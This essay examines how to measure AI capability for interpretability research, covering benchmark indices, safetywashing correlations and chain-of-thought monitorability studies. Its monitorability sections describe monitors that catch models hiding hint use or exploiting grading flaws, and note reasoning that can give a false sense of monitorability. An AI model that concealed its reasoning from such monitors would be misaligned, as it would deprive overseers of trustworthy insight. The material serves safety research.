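Even when two losses are comparable, equal values don't guarantee equal ability. Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) using artificial text generated by known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss. Once models were close to that minimum, training them for longer or making them larger still improved their performance on other tasks, with almost no change in loss. Models trained with a second objective designed to harm that performance could also reach the same loss but do worse on those tasks.

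This is a particular problem for interpretability research because loss depends only on a model's outputs. Two models can assign the same probabilities to every word, and so have the same loss, but represent the text differently inside. Liu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to do the other tasks using a model's internal activity. These worked better than classifiers that used the true word probabilities, so information must have been organised in the activity in a way that it wasn't in the probabilities alone.

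Du and colleagues replied that large language models are far from their minimum loss, so the result may not apply to them. Their own models performed equally at equal loss, but those models shared a design, a tokenizer and a training corpus. Du and colleagues listed mixture-of-experts models among the designs they had not tested.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained models on 125 billion tokens and varied both the number of experts (8 to 256 per layer) and how many of them processed each token. Adding experts steadily lowered the loss. As the loss fell, scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, improved, but scores on GSM8K, a test of math reasoning, improved only up to a point and then sometimes fell. Among models with the same loss, those that used more experts per token were better at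 reasoning. Reinforcement learning and extra computation at answer time did not remove this difference.

Keeping the design fixed may not be enough either, because Nakamura and colleagues produced similar differences by changing the learning rate and the starting weights. Ability can also change within a single run, as when Steerling-8B's MMLU score fell while its loss held steady.

Sparse and dense transformers differ in design, so the same concern applies to the 16-fold difference in circuit size. Two features of that study reduce the concern. Gao and colleagues required every circuit to reach the same loss on its own task, which matched performance on the 20 tasks directly. They also found that largely the same tokens were hard for sparse and dense models, with a correlation about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different random seeds. A similar claim about circuits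 for mathematical reasoning would need models matched on a reasoning test as well as on loss.

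## Can benchmark scores or a combined index stand for capability?

Some of the models that Nakamura and colleagues trained had the same loss but differed in mathematical reasoning, and only a reasoning benchmark revealed the difference. Benchmark scores also reflect what a model learns after pretraining, and outsiders can measure them without knowing a model's size or training compute. But a single benchmark can compare models only within a narrow range of ability.

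As *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out, GPT-2 and its predecessor GPT would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable. At the other extreme, the reasoning models o1 and o3 would both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer separates them. Many benchmarks reach that point within months. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model explores unfamiliar environments, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. A better model could score almost no higher on any of them. OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, still leaves room for improvement. OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

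When a benchmark saturates, the strongest models get similar scores, so they sit close together at the right-hand edge of a plot. Olah's sketch has its final decline at that end, and plotting the models so close together would make a gentle decline look steep.

Contamination occurs when benchmark questions appear in a model's training data. The model can then answer from memory, which can raise its measured capability without any gain in ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, cites studies in which trivial changes, such as new names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores drastically. Changing the names should not affect a model that has learned the arithmetic.

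### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model. It adapts item response theory, a method that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

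For a benchmark with α = 0.1 and *D* = 140, the formula predicts these scores:

| Capability | Expected score | Gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 27% | – |
| 140 | 50% | 23 |
| 150 | 73% | 23 |
| 160 | 88% | 15 |
| 170 | 95% | 7 |
| 180 | 98% | 3 |

A ten-point gain in capability raises the score on this benchmark from 27% to 50% in the middle of the range, but only from 88% to 95% near the top. If interpretability fell by the same amount with every ten points of capability, a plot of interpretability against benchmark score would show an increasingly steep decline above a capability of 150.

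Solving the formula for capability shows why a saturated benchmark says so little:

*C* = *D* + ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / α

Here *s* is the score as a fraction. On the same benchmark, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, and a rise from 98% to 99% to 7 points. One mislabelled question in a hundred could therefore substantially change the capability estimate for a strong model.

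Slopes differ between real benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to that difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

Two models that have taken different tests can be compared through a third model that has taken both. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test, a new model scores 50% on a hard test, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. A third model scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, the third model's capability is 20 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's, so the hard test is 30 points more difficult. Because the old and new models each scored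 50%, their capabilities equal the difficulties of their own tests, and the new model is 30 points more capable than the old one.

The real calculation estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once. The original version, in *A Rosetta Stone*, found the values that minimised the squared errors in the predicted scores. It used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which also gives each model a 90% interval, the range that probably contains its capability.

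Benchmark scores alone do not determine the index's scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On the original scale, which put WinoGrande's difficulty at zero, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. An index score of zero therefore does not mean an absence of ability, and scores of 150 and 130 do not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

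In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest value on the index, 162.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had 161.6.

A small gap in index scores between frontier models is weak evidence that one is more capable. The intervals for Claude Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro (159.0 to 164.9) overlap almost entirely, so either model could be ahead. The scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index. In June, the news site ProPakistani had reported 161 and 160 for the same two models. The set of benchmarks changes too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for 8 July announced seven new ones for the index. Anyone who plots interpretability against the index should record the date of the data and show each model's interval as a horizontal error bar.

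A frontier model's benchmark score may include work done by another model. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that could pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on roughly 8% of tasks when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its composite index. An interpretability measurement of Fable 5 alone would not match a score that both models contributed to.

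### Is one number enough?

A single number can stand for capability only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period with few data points will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The correlation among models of the same generation may therefore be weaker.

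This kind of correlation is narrower than the everyday idea of general intelligence. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. High correlations between benchmarks show that models improve on many tests together, but all the models could still be poor at something that no benchmark covers.

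Principal component analysis can test whether benchmark scores vary along more than one dimension. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. The second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half of the variance and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight, as expected of a measure of general capability. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Five Claude models had the highest scores, hence the name "Claudiness", and five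 OpenAI models had the lowest.

Epoch AI filled the table's many gaps with estimates based on the five most similar cases, so the exact percentages depend partly on that procedure. But the index's errors show a similar pattern. Claude models do better than their capability scores predict on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images.

Other researchers have found different numbers of dimensions. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one that year. Each analysis can reveal only dimensions on which its models and tests differ.

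*Benchmark Scores* offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. The benchmark table would look much the same in either world, though the post treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent one.

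If one ability accounts for all the benchmark scores, a trend in interpretability against the combined index might reflect how that ability changes a model's internal workings. If developers improve many abilities separately, the trend might not hold once their priorities change. A study of one kind of behaviour may be better off with a narrower measure, such as one of Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

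### Components, compute and size

Principal components can also connect benchmark scores to training compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed this approach, which they called "observational scaling laws", in 2024. They reduced a table of published benchmark scores to a few components, found that these rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute within a model family, and used them to predict performance on other tasks. They used existing models, so they didn't need to train a new series.

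*A Rosetta Stone* fitted a similar relationship for its capability score:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* reflects the quality of the training methods. The estimates of *k* were 0.18 for the first Llama family, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. On that scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, ten times the compute added about 0.41 units in the first family and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. Each family had only four models, and the paper itself is suspicious of the low figure for Llama 3.1. Within one of these families, then, switching from log compute to the capability score would barely change the shape of an interpretability curve. Across families it could change the order of the models, because *b* differs too.

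In a thesis, Kearns examined whether general capability partly reflects model size, using results on 19 reasoning tasks from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that parameter count could predict. Size therefore explains some of the agreement between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

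A standard factor analysis, which looks for hidden abilities behind the scores, found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Parameter count accounted for just under half of the variation in that factor (*R*² = 0.474). In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, size influences several abilities, which determine the scores through an S-shaped curve. This model produced three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

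Kearns presents this as removing a factor that stood in for size. However, a version with the S-shaped curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, with little contribution from size. Here too, an assumption about the shape of the scores changes the apparent number of abilities.

The structured model also predicted the top 20% of scores on tasks left out of the fit. Its average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. The improvement over observational scaling laws was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one task. The results suggest that benchmark components carry information that parameter count lacks, but they don't establish that the structured model is a better capability axis than observational scaling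 laws.

### Are the points equal?

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, meaning that in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Lewis disputes this in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that the index's spacing comes from its formula.

The formula assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark can have its own curve shape, the scores determine only the order of the models. Lewis thinks the choice of curve is a fairly minor problem in practice and worries more about the benchmarks, which change along with the models.

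Benchmark developers aim new tests at what current models can almost do. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. The fit can separate steeper tests from faster progress only if the shared curve is right. New tests can also change the mix of skills the index measures. If many of them involve coding, a model that is good at coding will score higher partly because the index gives coding more weight. Either effect could stretch the right-hand end of a curve that plots interpretability against the index.

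Epoch AI's case for the index is mostly practical. The index covers a much wider range of ability than any single benchmark, makes no assumptions about release dates or compute, and takes few resources because it reuses existing results. Its ranking broadly matches people's experience of the models. In *A Rosetta Stone*, the capability score also predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an *R*² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that the combined score captures something beyond the quirks of one test, though many models in the comparison were released at different times, which raises any such correlation.

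Most of this evidence supports the order of the models more than the distances between them. Lewis reports that index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple ranks. So the index is a reasonable axis for asking whether interpretability rises, falls or peaks among models whose index values clearly differ. A claim that interpretability falls faster at high capability needs a second plot that replaces the index values with ranks or a differently shaped curve.

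Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can tune models to benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. This matters more for interpretability than for most uses of the index, because outside researchers can study the internals only of models whose weights are public. If the index overrates those models, it will score them higher than equally capable closed models.

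### The coverage gap

The index is most precise for frontier models, but most measurements of internal interpretability come from small or old models. The September data begin in 2023 and leave out GPT-2, whose neurons Bills and colleagues tried to explain, and all the Pythia models that Tigges and colleagues used to study circuits. The data include the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 but not the 2-billion-parameter version.

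The small models that do appear have wide intervals. GPT-5.2's runs from 151.7 to 155.1, while Gemma 2B's runs from 82.6 to 100.3. Here is one family of open models from Alibaba, all designed for coding:

| Qwen2.5-Coder | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 87.3 | 63.1–99.4 |
| 1.5B | 102.4 | 88.1–110.7 |
| 3B | 107.2 | 94.2–115.1 |
| 7B | 112.7 | 102.3–119.1 |
| 14B | 116.1 | 106.5–121.6 |
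| 32B | 119.2 | 109.6–124.3 |

The estimates rise with model size, but neighbouring intervals overlap heavily. The models probably share some of that uncertainty, because it concerns how far the whole family is from the two anchor models. The order within the family may therefore be more reliable than the intervals suggest. The general index may also underrate these models, since Epoch AI cautions that highly specialised models can receive low scores.

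The gap comes partly from Epoch AI's focus on models that may be at the frontier, and partly from a rule that keeps out unreliable estimates. The rule requires a model to have at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% after adjustment for each benchmark's scale. Suppose a benchmark has four options per question, so that guessing earns 25%, and the adjustment counts 25% as zero. A raw score of 31% then becomes 8%, which is too low to count towards the four. Very weak models can score too low on every modern benchmark.

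Researchers could narrow the gap by running the same tests on several open model families, with the same prompts and scoring for every model. Pythia, Gemma and Qwen would be good candidates, since interpretability researchers already use all three. The tests should include easy ones already in Epoch AI's collection, such as HellaSwag, PIQA, LAMBADA and WinoGrande, because small models can score above chance on them. The models tested should also include several with well-measured positions on the index, to link the new results to the existing scale.

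This work would take little compute because the models are small, but it can't cover every model of interest. Gao and colleagues trained their weight-sparse transformers on Python code, so an exam in English would be a poor measure of their capability. Loss on a shared text is still the better axis for such models. Measuring a few models on both loss and benchmarks would show where the two axes overlap.

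Larger open models could help at the upper end of the capability range. On the September index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.7 and Gemma 4 31B scores 142.4, well above the models in most circuit studies. Because researchers can both read these models' chains of thought and examine their activations, they could check whether monitorability, the usual measure for closed frontier models, follows the same trend as measures of internal interpretability.

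### Testing a measure against general capability

A good score on an interpretability measure may only show that the model is generally capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to check for this in safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

The method starts with scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and WinoGrande, and rescales each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each model's capability score is its position on the first principal component of these results. This component explained 71% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have had no training in conversation. The method then calculates the rank correlation between capability and each safety measure, with every measure scored so that higher means safer.

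For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

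More capable models did better on ETHICS and TruthfulQA but were more sycophantic. ETHICS scores had an 82% correlation with training compute, so a developer could probably raise them just by training a bigger model.

Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One measure of it, the Brier score, had a 96% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a 20% correlation. The Brier score averages the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answers, so a model can improve it by getting more answers right, even if its confidence matches its accuracy no better than before. Calibration error compares only confidence with accuracy.

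Some interpretability measures may have the same fault as the Brier score. Ye and colleagues' method, which asks a model which example revealed a rule, may be one of them, since larger models may simply be better at the puzzles. A high correlation with general capability would support this explanation but not prove it, because models could also become more transparent as they improve. Researchers could test the two explanations by comparing models with equal capability scores and checking whether the measure still predicts how well people anticipate the models' behaviour.

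Something close to this test already exists for image models. Zimmermann and colleagues found a negative correlation between accuracy and their automated interpretability score, and Ren and colleagues used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score for vision models.

For language models, researchers would need a table of capability scores for the same models they have interpreted. The method doesn't depend on the Epoch index, so anyone could build one by running a dozen benchmarks on open models. Ren and colleagues included models as small as Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat. Their capability scores are relative to the set of models they analysed, so adding or removing models would change the scores. Researchers should also calculate the correlation within each model family, since pooling families can reverse a trend.

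The correlation can also miss a peak, because it detects only a general tendency to rise or fall. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, have interpretability scores of 0.3, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Interpretability rises sharply and then declines steadily, but the rank correlation is zero. A researcher who gets a result near zero should therefore plot the scores before concluding that interpretability doesn't depend on capability.

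## Are two models with the same score equally transparent?

Two models can reach the same benchmark score in different ways. A smaller model may match a larger one by writing a longer chain of thought, which usually leaves more of its work visible.

In an invented example, two models both solve 60% of a set of mathematics problems. The large model has 100 billion parameters and writes 1,000 tokens per problem, while the small one has 10 billion and writes 20,000. At about two operations per parameter for each token, the large model uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations on a problem and the small one uses 4 × 10¹⁴. The small model uses twice as much computation, but it gives a monitor twenty times as much text. It also does only a tenth as much computation between tokens, so it has less room to work things out without writing them down.

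A longer chain of thought isn't necessarily more informative. A small model might use its chain of thought badly or fill it with repetition, so researchers have to measure how informative the text is.

### Comparing models at equal capability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI summarises in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), provides the most direct measurement. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, making them deeper and wider as compute increased. It then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several settings of reasoning effort, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers.

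The company's test suite contains 13 monitorability evaluations of three types. In an intervention test, researchers change the model's input, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the problem has only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict a checkable property of the output, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its grading. The score is the product of the monitor's success rates on positive and negative cases.

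OpenAI plotted this score against the mean pass rate on GPQA-Diamond, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and Codeforces programming problems. Each model appears as a curve because its pass rate changes with reasoning effort. At equal pass rates, a smaller model reasoning for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger model reasoning briefly.

These invented results show how much the choice of comparison matters:

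| Model | Reasoning effort | Pass rate | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | 40% | 0.55 |
| Small | High | 60% | 0.75 |
| Large | Low | 60% | 0.60 |
| Large | Medium | 68% | 0.70 |
| Large | High | 75% | 0.78 |

When the small and large models both have a pass rate of 60%, their monitorability differs by 0.15. When both run at low effort, the more capable model is slightly easier to monitor. But if a developer replaces the small model at high effort with the large one at medium effort, capability rises and monitorability falls.

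The smaller model needs more inference compute to match the larger one at low effort, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A developer could instead use that extra compute to let the larger model reason for longer, which would give a slightly higher pass rate but less monitorability. OpenAI's comparison leaves out waiting time, which could also matter because long chains of thought take longer to generate.

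OpenAI trained only one model of each size in this study, so it couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. The "medium" model's monitorability was noticeably off trend, perhaps because of this variation. The pass rates come from mathematics, science and coding tests, which resemble the tasks used in reinforcement learning, so two models that match on those tests may not match on unfamiliar work. Many points on the plot are interpolations between the effort levels that OpenAI measured.

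Two models with the same pass rate may also have been tested on different questions. An intervention test is informative only if the hint changes the model's answers often enough, so researchers discard questions where it has little effect. But a hint that affects one model may have little effect on another. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the suite's datasets, along with a filter that is less easily misled by random variation. The new filter makes each model's score more reliable, but it still selects questions separately for each model.

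### Measuring reasoning effort

Effort settings are a poor basis for comparing models because the same setting can produce very different amounts of text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, therefore plots monitorability against the length of the chain of thought. Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, but the gap was smaller for longer chains. The gap was especially large at the medium effort setting because Astra wrote much shorter chains than Sol.

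Matching models on reasoning length is different from matching them on capability. Astra is more capable, so it would probably need less reasoning to reach Sol's score. Monitorability generally rises with reasoning length in these tests, so the monitorability gap could well be larger at equal capability than at equal length.

The ranking of the two models also depends on what the monitor reads. Astra was easier to monitor than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and final answers, but generally harder when it could read everything. In two of the tests with limited access, Astra was easier to monitor because its answers more often cited the information that had influenced them. In two others, it was because the monitor made more mistakes about Sol.

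Astra's chains may be shorter partly because it can do more without them. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well models solve mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. It measured a time horizon, which reflects how long the problems take people, of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra can therefore directly answer many problems that Sol has to work through in writing.

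### When larger models rely more on their reasoning

Larger models don't always rely less on their chain of thought. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) edits steps in a model's chain and checks whether the answer changes to match. On problems with four or more steps, which no model of up to 14 billion parameters could solve without a chain, larger models followed the edited steps more consistently. On two-step problems, larger models were better at answering without a chain, so the paper predicts that their reliance on short chains will eventually fall.

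These results may be compatible with OpenAI's. If a task is too long for any of the models to do internally, they all need the chain of thought, and a larger model may use it more reliably. If a model is large enough to do a task internally, it doesn't need the chain. Larger models could therefore rely on the chain more for some tasks and less for others.

The study also found that skill at the task predicted how much a model relied on its written steps, across model families, sizes and stages of training. This gives some support for a capability axis, but a narrow one, since the study measured skill on the same kind of problem rather than with a general benchmark. Following one's own written steps is also only one part of being monitorable. The largest models reached the top of the study's reliance scale, so the data can't show what happens at higher capability.

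A model's size is only a rough guide to how much computation it can do between tokens. ByteDance's Ouro models can run the same layers repeatedly before producing each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares versions with 4, 6 and 8 repetitions, which differ in hidden computation but not in parameter count. For such models, researchers should report the number of repetitions as well as the size.

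### Reinforcement learning at a fixed size

Reinforcement learning can change both capability and monitorability without changing the parameter count. In two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, monitorability rose during the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that two runs can't rule out a decline at much larger scales.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* followed the two quantities through training in more detail. The study trained copies of two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or a mixture of these. Instruction-following tasks reward a model for meeting explicit constraints. Most of the monitorability tests inserted hints into questions and asked a monitor whether the hint had influenced the answer.

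Capability rose in most of the runs, but its correlation with monitorability was weak, and the sign varied by model and task. In the DeepSeek model, more capable versions were more monitorable on mathematics but often less monitorable elsewhere. In Qwen3-4B, the correlation was negative on mathematics and positive on code. The paper calls monitorability "orthogonal" to capability, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two small models. The results do show that higher task scores don't reliably indicate higher monitorability.

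Training data made a clearer difference. Qwen3-4B's average monitorability peaked at 0.542 when it was trained on everything except instruction following, and at 0.639 when general training was followed by instruction-following tasks. For the DeepSeek model, the peaks were 0.420 and 0.566. The copies with the instruction-following stage trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800, so longer training may explain part of the gain. Better instruction following did not explain it, because instruction-following scores were only weakly related to monitorability.

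When the study raised the maximum response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the DeepSeek model's average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29, even though its task performance improved slightly. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding about longer reasoning, because OpenAI changed how long a finished model reasoned, whereas this study changed the length limit during training. A model can become more monitorable when it reasons for longer, even if training with a higher limit made its reasoning more diffuse.

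Test difficulty also matters. Both models were less monitorable on larger logic puzzles than on smaller ones, and on GPQA than on easier science questions. The study suggests that a model facing a problem beyond its ability may lean on a hint without explaining how. Monitorability could therefore appear to improve with capability partly because a fixed set of questions is easier for a stronger model.

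### Training for monitorability

Developers can also train for monitorability directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output that the prompt alone does not. For each prompt, the model writes several chains and outputs. The reward for one of these pairs is

*r* = (1/*L*) × ln(*p*ₒ / *p*ₐ)

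where *L* is the length of the output in tokens, *p*ₒ is the probability of the output given its own chain, and *p*ₐ is its average probability across all the chains written for that prompt.

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of three other chains. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the answer had a probability of 0.9 after all four chains, the reward would be zero, because knowing which chain the model wrote would not help a monitor predict the answer. A separate constraint limits how much the outputs that follow a given chain can change.

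Anwar and colleagues first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which lowered its average score for legibility and coverage on GPQA-Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their method then recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On AIME problems, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings. The method raised monitorability while preserving or improving accuracy on AIME and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was small in absolute terms, since the whole decline was only about 0.3 points, but all three judging models found an improvement.

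In a further experiment, Anwar and colleagues separated monitorability from length. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and used a monitor to predict from partial chains of thought whether the model's response would be safe.

| Training | Mean reasoning tokens | Monitor's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 482 | 63.8% |
| Reward for informative chains | 429 | 74.6% |
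| Reward for longer chains | 499 | 58.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, so random guessing would score 50%. The model trained to write informative chains was easier to monitor even though it wrote less. But it also gave fewer unsafe responses, and those that remained may have been easier to recognise, so clearer reasoning may not explain the whole gain.

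### What a claim about monitorability should include

A statement such as "models that score 70% on this benchmark are easy to monitor" is incomplete without the model's size and its reasoning effort, preferably measured as an average number of tokens. Because training can change monitorability even at a fixed size and reasoning length, the statement applies only to the version tested. It should also specify what the monitor could read and which monitor was used, since OpenAI found that larger and more capable monitors generally did better on the same model.

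Monitorability can rise after a model has finished answering, without changing its answers or benchmark score. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way, and gave the monitor the reasoning the models wrote in reply. This generally improved monitorability, especially at low reasoning effort.

The most informative plot would show each model as a curve across several levels of reasoning effort. Researchers could then compare models at equal scores or at equal lengths and say which comparison they made. If they don't know a closed model's size, they can still compare it with itself at different levels of effort.

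### Monitorability and internal mechanisms

One objection is that monitorability has little to do with understanding a model's internal mechanisms, the subject of Olah's sketch. A model could write clear, informative reasoning while nobody understood how its neurons produced it, and researchers could understand every circuit in a tiny transformer that writes no reasoning. A smaller model that reasons for longer may be easier to monitor, but that doesn't mean its features or circuits are easier to explain.

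Anwar and colleagues similarly treat monitorability as a weaker property than faithfulness. A chain of thought can leave out some causes of an answer and still help a monitor predict what the model will do. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports a possible example. As monitorability rose during training, the models' answers tended to attend less to the written reasoning and more to the prompt. The paper warns that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", in which the reasoning looks like the cause of an answer that actually depends on the prompt. But attention is only indirect evidence of what caused an answer.

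The study tested this more directly by changing the conclusion at the end of a model's reasoning and recording whether the answer changed. Versions of Qwen3-4B with higher monitorability scores usually followed the altered conclusions more often. The relationship was less consistent in the DeepSeek model. A high monitorability score can therefore indicate that the reasoning affects the answer, but researchers need to test this for each model.

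Monitorability and internal interpretability can both be tested by checking whether an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its text or internal activity. In the HarmBench experiment, training that made the written reasoning more informative made the outcome easier to predict from both the text and the activations. The balanced accuracy of a probe that read the activations rose from 71.4% to 80.2%, although a successful probe doesn't explain how the model reaches its decision.

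OpenAI regards the two approaches as complementary and suggests using its evaluations to compare monitors that rely on a model's internal mechanisms. Running such a monitor on every model in OpenAI's family, at every reasoning effort, would show whether the smaller models are also easier to predict from their internal mechanisms.

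## What does "human-level" mean when abilities are uneven?

In Olah's sketch, interpretability peaks near human performance, the only landmark on the horizontal axis. To locate human performance on an actual capability scale, researchers have to choose the tasks, the people to compare the model with, the time and tools that both get, and a rule for combining the results.

Whether a model counts as human-level can depend on which people it is compared with. On GPQA Diamond, skilled generalists score about 22%, slightly worse than guessing among four options, while experts in the field score about 81%. A model that scores 50% is far above the generalists and far below the experts. The conditions people work under matter too, since most people can reliably multiply two eight-digit numbers with a calculator but not in their heads.

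### Combining uneven skills

Suppose a model's skills, relative to an expert at 1, are 1.6 in mathematics, 1.3 in coding, 0.6 in planning and 0.7 in visual perception. These invented numbers can give several overall scores:

| Rule | Overall score | Relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.05 | Above |
| Geometric mean | 0.97 | Below |
| Harmonic mean | 0.89 | Below |
| Arithmetic mean, with each skill capped at 1 | 0.83 | Below |
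| Minimum | 0.60 | Below |

The arithmetic mean lets the model's strength in mathematics make up for its weakness in planning. The geometric mean (here the fourth root of the four skill scores multiplied together) reduces this compensation, and the minimum removes it. If interpretability peaks at human level, this model is past the peak when measured by the arithmetic mean, but short of it when measured by the geometric mean or the minimum.

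The result also depends on how researchers measure each skill. Suppose the 0.7 for visual perception means the model answers 63% of picture questions correctly and the expert 90%. The model then makes 37 mistakes for every 10 by the expert, so its relative skill based on error rates would be 10/37, or 0.27. The arithmetic mean would fall to 0.94, and the model would be below human level by every rule. The minimum and the capped mean avoid this problem because they reach 1 only when the model at least matches the expert on every skill, however researchers measure it.

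Requiring human-level performance on every skill is a harsh standard, even for people. If ten abilities were independent, only one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is higher, but most adults would still fail.

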